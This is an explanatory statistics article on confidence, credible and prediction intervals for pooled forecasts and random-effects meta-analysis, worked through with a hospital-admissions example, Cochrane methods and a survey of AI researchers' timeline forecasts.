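# Intervals for a pooled forecast: uncertainty about the average and uncertainty about the outcome

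## What an interval around a pooled forecast can refer to

A pooled forecast is the average of several models' or people's forecasts of the same thing. Epidemiologists, climate scientists, economists and pollsters use pooled forecasts, and they usually publish a range around the average to express uncertainty. That uncertainty may be about the average itself, the forecast that one more model would give, or the outcome being forecast. Computed from the same data, these three ranges can differ in width by a factor of two or more, and their common names do not distinguish them.

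Suppose that ten models forecast how many patients a city's hospitals will admit in one week. In hundreds of patients, the forecasts are 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 18 and 20. Their average, the *pooled mean*, is 15, or 1,500 patients. Someone planning staff for that week could ask three questions:

- What would the average be over a great many models like these?
- What would an eleventh model forecast?
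- How many patients will come?

The average forecast over a very large number of models is a fixed but unknown number. The estimate from these ten models is 15, but another ten might have given 14 or 16. Each additional model reduces this uncertainty, and with thousands of models almost none would remain.

The phrase "many models like these" needs some explaining, because no stock of thousands of hospital models exists. Medical statisticians meet the same difficulty in meta-analysis, the pooling of results from separate studies. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) concede that the classical approach treats the effects in the studies as a sample from an imaginary population. They see an advantage in starting instead from a judgement called exchangeability: the effects may well differ, but before seeing the results one has no reason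 to expect any particular study's effect to be larger than another's, so shuffling the labels would change nothing. A hospital planner can treat the ten models as exchangeable if she has no idea which will come out high, but if she knows that one of them always runs high in winter, she would at least have to adjust for that first.

The ten models' forecasts range from 10 to 20, and an eleventh could easily be well away from the average, at 12 or 19 for example. Collecting more models would give a more precise estimate of the spread but would not reduce it.

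The number of patients depends on what happens in the city, so the models' forecasts can agree with one another and still be wrong. If all ten models fail to account for a norovirus outbreak, an eleventh that relies on the same data will probably fail to account for it too, and its forecast will be close to the others but too low. Even a model that accounted for the outbreak could not predict every accident and fall in an ordinary week.

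### Spread and precision

We can measure how much the ten models disagree from the differences between their forecasts and the pooled mean. The squares of these differences add up to 78. Dividing by nine, one fewer than the number of models, gives the *variance*, 8.67. Dividing by ten would slightly underestimate the variance on average, because forecasts lie closer to their own average than to the long-run one. The square root of the variance is the *standard deviation*, 2.94. It is in hundreds of patients, like the forecasts, so a typical model is roughly 300 patients from the average.

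The *standard error* measures how much the average would vary across repeated draws of ten new models. For independent models, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of models, which is about 0.93 here. Using forty models instead of ten would halve the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same.

Habibzadeh (2025) writes in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* that the standard deviation describes the dispersion of the data and the standard error describes the precision of the mean. People who work with both every day still confuse them, and *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists entering one in place of the other among the most common data-entry errors in such reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question. With ten models, this mistake makes the figure more than three times too large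 or too small.

### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a procedure that, over many repetitions, produces ranges containing a fixed unknown quantity a stated share of the time. For a pooled forecast, that quantity is usually the long-run average. Each repetition redoes the whole exercise with new models, giving a new average and a new interval.

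A *credible interval* comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before looking at the data (the prior), updates it with the data (the posterior), and reports a range that holds, say, 95% of the updated probability. The unknown quantity can be the long-run average, the variance between models, or next week's admissions.

A *prediction interval* is a range for a value not yet observed, whether that is a new model's forecast or the outcome itself. Doctors routinely use similar ranges. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) gives the example of the reference range for birthweight, which shows where individual infants fall across the population. This range is much wider than the interval for the average birthweight.

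Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace the calculation of an interval for a new observation to Ronald Fisher in 1935, and the term "prediction interval" apparently to Proschan in 1953, who proposed it because "confidence interval" generally refers to population parameters, fixed quantities such as a long-run average. Not everyone adopted the new term. Thatcher still wrote of a "confidence limit for the prediction" in 1964, and Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, noted that some forecasters continued to call the range around a forecast a confidence interval. Chatfield objected that a future value is random at the time of the forecast while a parameter is only unknown, so the two intervals involve different sorts of probability statement. A range labeled "95% confidence interval" beside a forecast may therefore be a prediction interval.

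### Two separate choices

An analyst who puts an interval around a pooled forecast chooses both a method (confidence or credible) and a subject (the average or a new value). Either method can go with either subject, so there are four possible intervals, and 95% means something different for each.

| | **The average over many models** | **A new value** |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequentist** | *Confidence interval for the mean.* If one repeated the exercise with fresh models, 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run average. | *Frequentist prediction interval.* If one repeated the exercise and drew a new value each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the new value that went with them. |
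| **Bayesian** | *Credible interval for the mean.* Given the prior, the statistical model and the data, the long-run average has a 95% probability of lying in this range. | *Posterior predictive interval.* Given the prior, the statistical model and the data, the new value has a 95% probability of lying in this range. |

Higgins and colleagues calculated all four intervals from one set of data. They pooled 14 studies that compared people with eating disorders and healthy controls on "set shifting", the ability to move back and forth between tasks. Positive numbers mean a greater deficiency in the patients. In the classical analysis, the interval for the average effect was 0.19 to 0.53, and the interval for the effect in a new study was −0.01 to 0.74. In the Bayesian analysis, the intervals were 0.18 to 0.55 for the average and −0.12 to 0.84 for a new study.

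The two methods gave intervals of similar width for the average, 0.34 and 0.37. Under either method, the interval for a new study was more than twice as wide and included zero, which means no difference. The choice of method had some effect on this wider interval, because the Bayesian analysis allowed more fully for uncertainty about how much the studies differ. But with two other priors, the Bayesian interval was roughly −0.01 to 0.73, nearly the same as the classical one.

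The word "credible" doesn't distinguish these intervals. Higgins and colleagues label both of their Bayesian intervals "95% credible interval", the one for the average and the one more than twice as wide. A note in the paper also applies the word to the classical interval for the average. With normally distributed forecasts and the standard uninformative prior, a credible interval for the mean is identical to the confidence interval. So a forecaster who switches from a confidence interval to a credible interval for the pooled mean, hoping to cover the number of patients who turn up, may get the same interval under a different name.

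Very different data can also give the same interval for the average. Riley and colleagues invented two sets of ten trials of a blood-pressure drug. Both gave an average effect of −0.33 with a confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.18, where negative numbers favour the drug. The trials in one set differed only by chance, while those in the other showed *heterogeneity*, real differences between the effects that the trials were estimating. In the second set, the prediction interval for a new setting ran from −0.76 to 0.09, so the drug worked on average but might do nothing in some places. Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, warns in its handbook that a large number of studies can give a very narrow confidence interval around the mean even when the effects vary a great deal.

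For a pooled forecast, "a new value" in the right-hand column of the table can mean either an eleventh model's forecast or the admissions themselves. A similar ambiguity arises in the medical literature. In the set-shifting example, the new value is the true effect in a new study. The estimate that the study would publish also includes sampling error, and Higgins and colleagues point out that an interval for it would depend on the study's size. The term "posterior predictive" identifies the method and indicates that the value is new, but a posterior predictive interval could be for an eleventh model's forecast rather than for admissions.

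### What the 95% applies to

The most common mistake about a confidence interval is to read it as a credible interval, concluding that a 95% interval for the long-run average has a 95% chance of containing it. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this the fundamental confidence fallacy. The 95% is how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the long-run average if it were repeated many times. Any one computed interval either contains that average or does not, and confidence interval theory does not give a probability that it does.

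In the simplest example, which is deliberately silly, a procedure takes two observations from a population. If the first is larger than the second, it reports an interval containing every number; otherwise it reports an empty interval. Over many repetitions, the interval contains the population's average half the time, so it meets the definition of a 50% confidence interval. But nobody who had seen the interval would say it had a 50% chance of containing the average.

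Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, considered whether the percentage applies to an interval already calculated and replied that "the answer is obviously in the negative". His contemporary Bowley wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick", since people want to know the chance that the quantity lies within these particular limits. A credible interval gives that chance but requires a prior. Analysts with different priors can get different intervals from the same data, so Cochrane advises checking how far the result depends on the assumptions.

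For the average of ten well-behaved forecasts, the first error, taking a confidence interval for a range of probability, does little harm in practice, because a Bayesian with an uninformative prior would have reported nearly the same limits. In less tidy problems, according to Morey and colleagues, a confidence interval can exclude nearly every reasonable value. The second error, taking the interval for a prediction of future outcomes, does more harm. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* and found that people often make both errors.

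A confidence interval for an average contains the next average less often than its stated rate. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* describes two independent studies of the same quantity, both unbiased and equally precise. The 95% interval from one contains the estimate from the other only 83% of the time, because both estimates vary. Under the same ideal conditions, the 83% figure also applies to the averages of two separate batches of hospital models. A single new model varies far more than an average of ten, so the interval for the average will miss it more often.

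A frequentist prediction interval refers to the new value, but its 95% is again an average over repetitions, and the coverage of individual intervals can be far from 95%. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Matrai, Koi and colleagues (2024) simulated thousands of meta-analyses and measured how much of the distribution of true effects each interval covered. One method's intervals covered close to 95% on average, even with only three to five studies. But with five studies, 60 to 70% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the distribution, and a few covered only 20 to 60%, which lowered the average. The coverage of individual intervals clustered near 95% only when there were about 100 studies with large differences between them.

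An analyst who sees only one interval, rather than a long run of them, may prefer the stricter guarantee of a *tolerance interval*. It contains at least a chosen share of the distribution, such as 80%, in a chosen share of repetitions, such as 95%. The difficulty Matrai and colleagues describe is milder for ten forecasts with no sampling error of their own than for five small trials, but ten values still give only a rough estimate of how widely models differ.

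The Bayesian version handles that roughness inside the calculation. For every possible combination of long-run average and spread there is a distribution of new values, and the analyst averages these distributions, giving more weight to the combinations that the data and prior make more probable. In symbols, with y for the new value, x for the data and θ for the unknown average and spread:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | x) dθ

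The middle 95% of the result is the posterior predictive interval, and the 95% probability applies to this particular interval. The interval is only as good as p(y | θ), the assumed link between the unknowns θ and the new value y. For an eleventh model, the link is fairly natural because the new model comes from the same population as the other ten. For the admissions, the analyst has to get the link from elsewhere, such as the range around each model's own forecast or a record of earlier forecast errors.

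## Calculating the interval for the pooled mean

Calculating an interval for the pooled mean takes four steps. For the ten hospital forecasts, in hundreds of patients, they go as follows.

1. **Choose the weights.** The planner has no reason to trust one model more than another, so each gets the same weight.
2. **Compute the mean.** Multiply each forecast by its weight, add up the products and divide by the sum of the weights. The result is 15.
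3. **Compute the standard error of the mean.** With equal weights, this is 2.94 / √10 = 0.93, as before.
4. **Choose the multiplier.** For a 95% interval from ten forecasts it is 2.26. Since 2.26 × 0.93 is 2.1, the interval runs from 12.9 to 17.1, or from 1,290 to 1,710 patients.

If the planner knew the true standard deviation of models like these, the multiplier would be 1.96, from the normal distribution. She has only an estimate from ten forecasts, which could be too low, so she takes a larger multiplier from the *t distribution*. This multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, here one fewer than the number of forecasts. It is 12.71 for two forecasts, 4.30 for three and 2.02 for forty.

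Unequal weights usually make the mean less precise when the models are equally variable. The standard error is then the standard deviation times √(Σw²) / Σw, where w stands for the weights. If the planner gives one model three times the weight of each of the others, the standard error rises from 0.93 to 1.04, as if she had eight equally weighted models instead of ten. This loss of precision may be worth accepting if the favoured model is better.

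### Weights for studies with sampling error

The hospital forecasts have no standard errors, but each study in a medical meta-analysis has its own, because it included a limited number of patients and its result would have been slightly different with others. The square of the standard error is the study's sampling variance, v.

If all the studies are estimating the same effect, the best weight for each is one over its sampling variance. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, explain that this choice minimises the uncertainty of the pooled estimate. It is the *common-effect* method, also known as fixed-effect. The *random-effects* method allows the studies to have different true effects, which vary around their average with variance τ² (tau squared). The analyst has to estimate τ² from the same data and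 adds it to each study's sampling variance:

common-effect weight: w = 1 / v

random-effects weight: w = 1 / (v + τ²)

variance of the mean, with either set of weights: 1 / Σw

Suppose the numbers from 10 to 20 were the results of ten studies, each with a standard error of 1. The common-effect weights add up to 10, so the standard error of the mean is 0.32 and the interval is 14.4 to 15.6. But the lowest and highest results are each five standard errors from the mean, which sampling error would almost never produce. The observed variance is 8.67, and sampling error accounts for 1 of that, so a simple estimate of τ² is 7.67. With random-effects weights, the standard error is 0.93 and the interval, still using 1.96, is 13.2 to 16.8. The common-effect interval is about a third as wide. Larger studies would narrow it further, even if their results were just as far apart.

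Adding τ² also makes the weights more equal. A study with a sampling variance of 0.25 gets 16 times the weight of a study with a variance of 4 under the common-effect model, but only about 1.5 times the weight under the random-effects model. Small studies therefore have more influence on the pooled mean, which is a drawback if they are biased. For example, if journals publish small studies mainly when the results are striking, the random-effects mean moves towards those results.

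Deeks and colleagues do not generally recommend either method over the other. Many statisticians prefer random effects because studies rarely have identical true effects. Others reply that the common-effect method needs fewer assumptions and still gives a typical effect for the studies included. But its interval does not describe the average over many more studies like these, so random effects is better for estimating that average. Deeks and colleagues firmly reject the common practice of choosing between the methods based on a statistical test for heterogeneity.

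### The Hartung-Knapp correction

A random-effects interval that uses 1.96 (a Wald-type interval) is still too narrow when there are few studies. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues point out in *Methods to calculate uncertainty in the estimated overall effect size* (2018) that it ignores the uncertainty in the estimates of τ² and of the sampling variances. It works well only with many studies, but medical meta-analyses typically have fewer than 20.

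Hartung and Knapp, and independently Sidik and Jonkman, proposed a correction with two parts. It replaces 1.96 with the multiplier from the t distribution, and it multiplies the variance of the mean by a factor q:

q = Σ w(y − m)² / (k − 1)

Here y is a study's result, m the pooled mean, w the random-effects weight and k the number of studies. The factor compares the actual spread of the results around the mean with the spread implied by the weights, and is close to 1 when the two agree.

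When all the weights are equal, they cancel out, and the corrected variance is the observed variance divided by the number of studies. The Hartung-Knapp interval for the ten invented studies is therefore 12.9 to 17.1, the same as for the ten hospital models. The four-step calculation is the Hartung-Knapp method with equal weights.

In *Random effects meta-analysis*, Partlett and Riley (2016) simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many situations to test how often these intervals contain the true mean. The figures below are for studies of similar size, where the variance of the true effects (τ²) was ten times the sampling variance.

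| **Number of studies** | **Wald-type interval** | **Hartung-Knapp interval** |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 94.9% | 95.2% |

The correction did less well with a mixture of large and small studies. With three studies of mixed size and the same τ², the Hartung-Knapp interval contained the mean 85.3% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the Wald-type interval.

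If the results lie very close together, q can be so small that the correction narrows the interval. With ten studies, this happens when q is below about 0.75. Veroniki and McKenzie (2024), in *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan*, give an example from a review of social-norms programmes for alcohol-related problems, where the estimate of τ² was zero. The Wald-type interval was −0.95 to 0.04 and the Hartung-Knapp interval was −0.77 to −0.14, so only the corrected interval excluded zero, meaning no effect. Setting q to 1 whenever it falls below 1 prevents this narrowing but can make the interval too wide. In Partlett and Riley's simulations with three similar studies and τ² equal to the sampling variance, the modified interval contained the mean 99.8% of the time.

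Cochrane now recommends the Hartung-Knapp interval when the estimate of τ² is above zero and there are more than two studies, and the Wald-type interval otherwise. Its software, RevMan, still calculates the Wald-type interval by default but prompts users to switch when these conditions hold. For two or three studies, Deeks and colleagues advise calculating both, since the Wald-type interval is probably too narrow and the Hartung-Knapp interval may be far too wide. In their example, three studies all found a benefit, but the Hartung-Knapp interval extended to large harm.

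### The Bayesian interval for the mean

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior for the long-run average and another for the spread of the models. With the standard uninformative priors, the credible interval for the average of the ten hospital models is again 12.9 to 17.1. The posterior also gives the probability that the average lies above or below any chosen value. For instance, there is about a 16% chance that the long-run average of such models is above 1,600 patients, which is different from the chance that more than 1,600 patients will come.

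An informative prior moves the interval and usually narrows it. Suppose the planner has worked with similar models before and expects their long-run average to be about 13, with a standard deviation of 2. If, for simplicity, she treats the spread of the models as known, she can weight the prior and the new average by the inverse of their variances, 4 and 0.87. The posterior mean is then 14.6, and the 95% interval is 13.0 to 16.3. Her prior has to be about what models forecast. Admissions in earlier winters are evidence about the outcome, and they are relevant to the models' average only to the extent that the models have tracked admissions.

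In meta-analysis, priors for the average effect are usually uninformative, because many researchers object to mixing trial data with opinion. Informative priors for τ² are more common. They help most when there are fewer than about five or ten studies, too few to estimate τ² well. Deeks and colleagues mention libraries of such priors derived from thousands of earlier Cochrane meta-analyses. The Bayesian calculation also includes the remaining uncertainty about τ² in the interval for the mean, so the interval needs no separate correction.

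### Resampling the forecasters

The *bootstrap* replaces the formula for the standard error with repeated sampling from the data. A computer draws ten forecasts at random from the hospital planner's ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. One sample might be 12, 12, 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 16, 18 and 20, which has an average of 15.4. After thousands of samples, the bootstrap interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the averages.

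For the ten models, this interval is roughly 13.3 to 16.7. It is narrower than the t interval of 12.9 to 17.1 because the simple bootstrap slightly underestimates the variance in small samples and doesn't widen the interval to compensate, as the larger t multiplier does. The difference is negligible with hundreds of forecasters. The bootstrap also works for averages that have no convenient formula, such as an average of whole probability curves.

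Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used this method for a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves by taking the mean probability at each year. To draw a band around the average, they resampled the respondents 10,000 times and plotted the 95% interval for the averaged probability at each year. They resampled people rather than individual answers because one person's three answers are not independent.

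The band shows how much the averaged curve might change with a different sample of similar respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,714 researchers answered this question in 2023, up from 461 in 2022. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047, and the band was narrower than the year before. The paper attributes this to the larger sample and notes that the respondents' predictions had not converged. If respondents had disagreed as much as they did in 2022, the extra answers alone would have roughly halved the band's width.

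Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to show how much the researchers disagreed. He combined the question about tasks with a similar one about occupations and found that a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%. The band around the average does not show this range.

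The interval also leaves out the effect of the survey's design. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities gave, on average, a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years gave a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally. Asking more people the same questions would narrow the interval but wouldn't close the gap between the groups. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, and resampling these respondents can't show how the others would have answered. Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias and found none that would change the results much. Adamczewski found that the averaging method also matters, because using the median probability at each year instead of the mean concentrates the forecast in a shorter span of years.

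The band shows uncertainty about the height of the averaged curve, not a range for the date when machines will reach this level. The curve itself shows the respondents' uncertainty about the date, rising from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047.

### When the models are not independent

The calculations so far treat the models as independent. Suppose the ten hospital models were all trained on the same year's records. If that year was unusually mild, all ten will tend to forecast too few patients, and so would any further models trained on it. The planner presumably wants the average over models trained on other years' records as well, and these ten provide less information about that average than ten independent models would.

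To see by how much, let each of n models have variance σ² and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of their sum has n terms of σ², one for each model, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², because each pair counts twice. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

When r = 0, the variance of the mean is σ²/n. When r is positive, the variance approaches rσ² as n grows and never falls below it. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, the same formula applies with r as their mean.

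If r = 0.3 for the ten models, the factor (1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 is 0.37, compared with 0.1 for independent models. The variance σ² is also larger than the observed 8.67, because correlated models lie closer to their average than independent ones. On average, the observed variance is (1 − r) times σ², so σ² is about 8.67 / 0.7 = 12.4. The variance of the mean is then 12.4 × 0.37 = 4.6, and the standard error is 2.14. With the same multiplier of 2.26, the interval runs from 10.2 to 19.8, more than twice as wide as before.

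Adding models hardly helps, as the standard errors below show. They assume that the observed standard deviation remains 2.94.

| **Number of models** | **Standard error if independent** | **Standard error if r = 0.3** |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 2.14 |
| 40 | 0.47 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.93 |

Ten models with this correlation give as precise an average as 2.7 independent ones, and no number of them can do better than 3.3.

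The planner cannot estimate r from the ten forecasts alone, because an influence common to all of them moves the average and leaves the differences between the models unchanged. She would need forecasts from many earlier weeks, or at least a list of which models share data and methods. If a few teams submitted several models each, she can resample whole teams, as Grace and colleagues resampled whole respondents. This accounts for similarity within teams but not for anything that all the teams have in common.

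### When to use this interval

The interval for the pooled mean is the right one when the question is about an average. A health service deciding whether to offer a drug in hundreds of hospitals may care mainly about the drug's average effect, since better and worse results in individual hospitals will partly cancel out.

It also suits comparisons between groups or methods. To find out whether statistical models forecast more admissions than models that simulate the spread of disease, the planner would calculate an interval for the difference between the two averages. Grace and colleagues made a comparison of this kind between their 2022 and 2023 surveys. The averaged curve for the automation of all occupations reached 50% in 2164 in the first survey and in 2116 in the second. Among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, the shift between surveys was larger than chance would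 readily explain (p = 0.0052).

A planner can also use the standard error to judge whether collecting more models is worthwhile. If she increases the number of independent models from n to N, the variance of the change in the average is σ² × (1/n − 1/N). For an increase from ten models to forty, that is 8.67 × 0.075 = 0.65, so the average would typically move by about 0.8, or 80 patients. If a change of 80 patients would not alter the staffing plan, she can stop at ten.

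## How disagreement widens the interval for a new model or study

The interval for the pooled mean of the ten hospital models runs from 1,290 to 1,710 patients. Four of the ten forecasts lie outside it, so it would be a poor guide to what an eleventh model would forecast.

An eleventh forecast can differ from the pooled mean for two reasons. Models vary around their long-run average with variance σ², and the mean of n models misses that long-run average by an error of its own, with variance σ²/n. The new model played no part in calculating the mean, so for independent models the two errors are independent and their variances add:

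variance of the difference = σ² + σ²/n

For the ten models, the variance is 8.67 + 0.87 = 9.53, and its square root is 3.09. With the same multiplier as for the mean, 2.26, the 95% prediction interval for an eleventh model is 15 ± 7.0, or 8.0 to 22.0. It is more than three times as wide as the interval for the mean, and disagreement between the models accounts for ten-elevenths of the variance.

If the ten models share an influence, such as one mild year of training data, this interval still works for an eleventh model trained on the same year, because the influence shifts the new forecast and the mean together. A model trained on another year's records could be further from the mean. With the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the variance is 12.4 for such a model and 4.6 for the mean, so the interval runs from 5.7 to 24.3.

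### Allowing for sampling error

The planner can see exactly what each model forecasts, but an analyst doing a meta-analysis sees only each study's result, which is the study's true effect plus sampling error. Higgins and colleagues derived a prediction interval for the true effect in a new study as follows.

1. The true effects vary around their average with variance τ², in a normal distribution, and the new study's effect comes from the same distribution.
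2. The pooled mean, m, misses that average by an error whose variance is the square of its standard error, SE².
3. The two are independent, so the variance of the difference between the new effect and m is τ² + SE².
4. The analyst has only an estimate of τ², so the multiplier t comes from the t distribution, with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k studies.

The interval is then:

m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

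Suppose again that the numbers from 10 to 20 are the results of ten studies, each with a standard error of 1. The estimate of τ² is 7.67 and the standard error of the mean is 0.93. Adding τ² to the square of that standard error gives 8.53, whose square root is 2.92. With eight degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.31, so the interval for a new study is 8.3 to 21.7.

With 100 studies and the same τ², the interval for the mean would shrink from ±2.1 to ±0.6, but the interval for a new study would shrink only from ±6.7 to ±5.5. Adding more studies could never bring it below ±5.4.

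Step 4 is the weakest part of the derivation. For exact, normally distributed forecasts, the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom is correct. No such simple result exists when the forecasts have sampling error, and k − 2 was a compromise among proposals that ranged from k − 4 to k − 1. Jackson and White (2018), in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, call it ad hoc. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, find the choice of degrees of freedom relatively arbitrary.

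The choice between k − 1 and k − 2 degrees of freedom makes little difference with many studies. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) uses k − 1 for seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps, which gives an interval from −1.60 to 0.58, where negative numbers favour steroids. With k − 2 the interval would be −1.66 to 0.64. With three studies, however, the multiplier is 4.30 for k − 1 and 12.71 for k − 2.

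### Estimating τ²

Sampling error makes study results more spread out than the true effects behind them, so Higgins and colleagues warn against using the raw spread of results to predict a new effect.

The most familiar way to take out the part due to sampling error is the DerSimonian-Laird estimator. It starts from a weighted sum of squared differences, Q, which uses the common-effect weights, w, and the common-effect mean, m:

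Q = Σ w(y − m)²

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

If the studies differed only by chance, Q would average k − 1. The formula treats any excess as heterogeneity, and dividing by the denominator converts it to the scale of the results. For the ten invented studies, Q is 78, and k − 1 and the denominator are both 9, so τ² is (78 − 9)/9 = 7.67. When sampling variances are equal, the formula gives the same answer as the subtraction used earlier.

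Another common estimator, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), assumes normal distributions and repeatedly updates the weights and τ² until they stop changing. Its estimate can differ considerably from the DerSimonian-Laird estimate. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, re-analysed the ten invented blood-pressure trials with real differences between them. They estimated τ² as 0.023 with DerSimonian-Laird and 0.070 with REML. The prediction interval was −0.76 to 0.09 with DerSimonian-Laird and −0.99 to 0.33 with REML. The REML interval also used the Hartung-Knapp variance for the mean.

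Either estimate is rough when there are few studies. A standard method called Q-profile finds the values of τ² that are compatible with the observed spread. For the ten studies with standard errors of 1, its 95% confidence interval for τ² is 3.1 to 27.9. The prediction interval would be 11.3 to 18.7 if τ² were known to be 3.1, and 4.1 to 25.9 if it were known to be 27.9.

Many meta-analyses report a different measure of heterogeneity, I², which is roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences:

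I² = τ² / (τ² + typical sampling variance)

For the ten studies, I² is 7.67/8.67, or 88%. Because I² is a proportion, it doesn't measure how far apart the effects are. Dividing every standard error and every distance from the mean by ten would leave I² at 88% but narrow the prediction interval to 14.3 to 15.7. I² also rises as studies get larger, even if their true effects stay the same.

Two of the datasets that Nagashima and colleagues re-analysed, one of set-shifting studies and one of blood-pressure trials, had the same DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ², 0.023. I² was 22.5% for the set-shifting studies and 70.5% for the blood-pressure trials, because the blood-pressure trials were more precise. The prediction intervals still had similar widths, 0.76 and 0.85.

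### When the estimate of τ² is zero

Suppose the ten studies had the same results, from 10 to 20, but standard errors of 3. The sampling variance would be 9, slightly more than the observed variance of 8.67, so subtracting it would give a negative number. Analysts replace that number with zero because a variance can't be negative. The formula then gives a prediction interval of 12.8 to 17.2, less than half as wide as the interval from the more precise studies.

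The data in this case are compatible with no heterogeneity but also with a lot of it. Jackson and White give a real example of 12 small studies of rapid smoking, an unpleasant procedure meant to help people give up cigarettes. Three estimators gave a τ² of zero, but its 95% confidence interval extended to 0.90. The average effect was 0.65 on the log odds scale, where positive numbers favour the treatment. If τ² were 0.90 and the average were still 0.65, the treatment would be worse than the control in about a quarter of settings.

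IntHout and colleagues examined 920 Cochrane meta-analyses with statistically significant average effects and found that the estimated heterogeneity was zero in 441 of them. They recalculated the prediction intervals for those 441 assuming an I² of 20%, which is usually considered low. Of the recalculated intervals, 74.6% included values on both sides of no effect.

A less arbitrary solution is to use the whole range of plausible values for τ². Nagashima and colleagues do this with a *confidence distribution*, which combines the confidence intervals at every level into one distribution without a prior. Noma and Schwarzer (2026) propose a newer version in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*. A computer draws a value of τ² from its confidence distribution, then an average effect that is plausible given that τ², then a new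 study's effect around that average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the prediction interval spans the middle 95% of the new effects.

They applied several methods to six comparisons of vitamin K antagonists, a class of anticoagulant, with placebo or control for preventing stroke. The estimate of τ² was zero, with an upper confidence limit of 0.667. The effects below are odds ratios, and values under 1 favour the drug.

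| **Interval** | **Lower limit** | **Upper limit** |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the average (standard) | 0.271 | 0.513 |
| Prediction interval, standard formula | 0.237 | 0.586 |
| Prediction interval, Nagashima and colleagues | 0.193 | 0.735 |
| Prediction interval, Noma and Schwarzer | 0.195 | 0.767 |

The standard prediction interval is slightly wider than the confidence interval, and only because its multiplier is larger. The other two allow for heterogeneity that might not have shown up in six comparisons. All of these intervals still favour the drug.

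### Cochrane reviews with significant averages

The remaining 479 significant meta-analyses that IntHout and colleagues examined had estimated heterogeneity above zero. In 72.4% of them, the 95% prediction interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 20.3%, it included an opposite effect as large as the average one. For example, the average odds ratio might be 2 while the interval extended down to 0.5.

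The prediction interval excluded the null value in 71.5% of the meta-analyses with low heterogeneity (I² below 30%), but in only 5 of 206 (2.4%) with high heterogeneity (I² above 60%).

An interval that includes zero may lie mostly on one side of it, so these figures don't mean that 72.4% of the treatments fail somewhere. For the nasal polyps trials, the interval extended well into harm, to 0.58, but IntHout and colleagues estimated the probability of no benefit in a new study at 14.7%.

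Some of the intervals may also be wide because the meta-analyses were small. The wider collection they came from had a median of only four studies per meta-analysis. Matrai and colleagues attribute the large share of intervals that included zero to this. The figures give that explanation only limited support, since the share was 69.1% for meta-analyses with up to six studies and 74.1% for larger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But larger meta-analyses can detect smaller average effects, and an interval around a small effect is more likely to include zero. The comparison therefore can't separate real variation in the effects from poor estimates of that variation.

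### How often the intervals contain the new effect

For each simulated meta-analysis, Partlett and Riley also drew a new effect and checked whether the standard 95% prediction interval contained it. The table shows how often it did when all the studies were similar in size.

| **Number of studies** | **τ² ten times the sampling variance** | **τ² equal to the sampling variance** | **τ² a tenth of the sampling variance** |
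|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| 7 | 94.9% | 89.0% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 88.3% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 94.6% | 94.9% | 91.5% |

With three studies, the multiplier of 12.71 makes the interval so wide that it hardly ever misses. With five or more studies and large heterogeneity, the formula works well. The middle column is more worrying because coverage falls as the number of studies rises from three to ten. This happens because the multiplier drops from 12.71 to 2.31 while the estimate of τ² is still poor and often zero.

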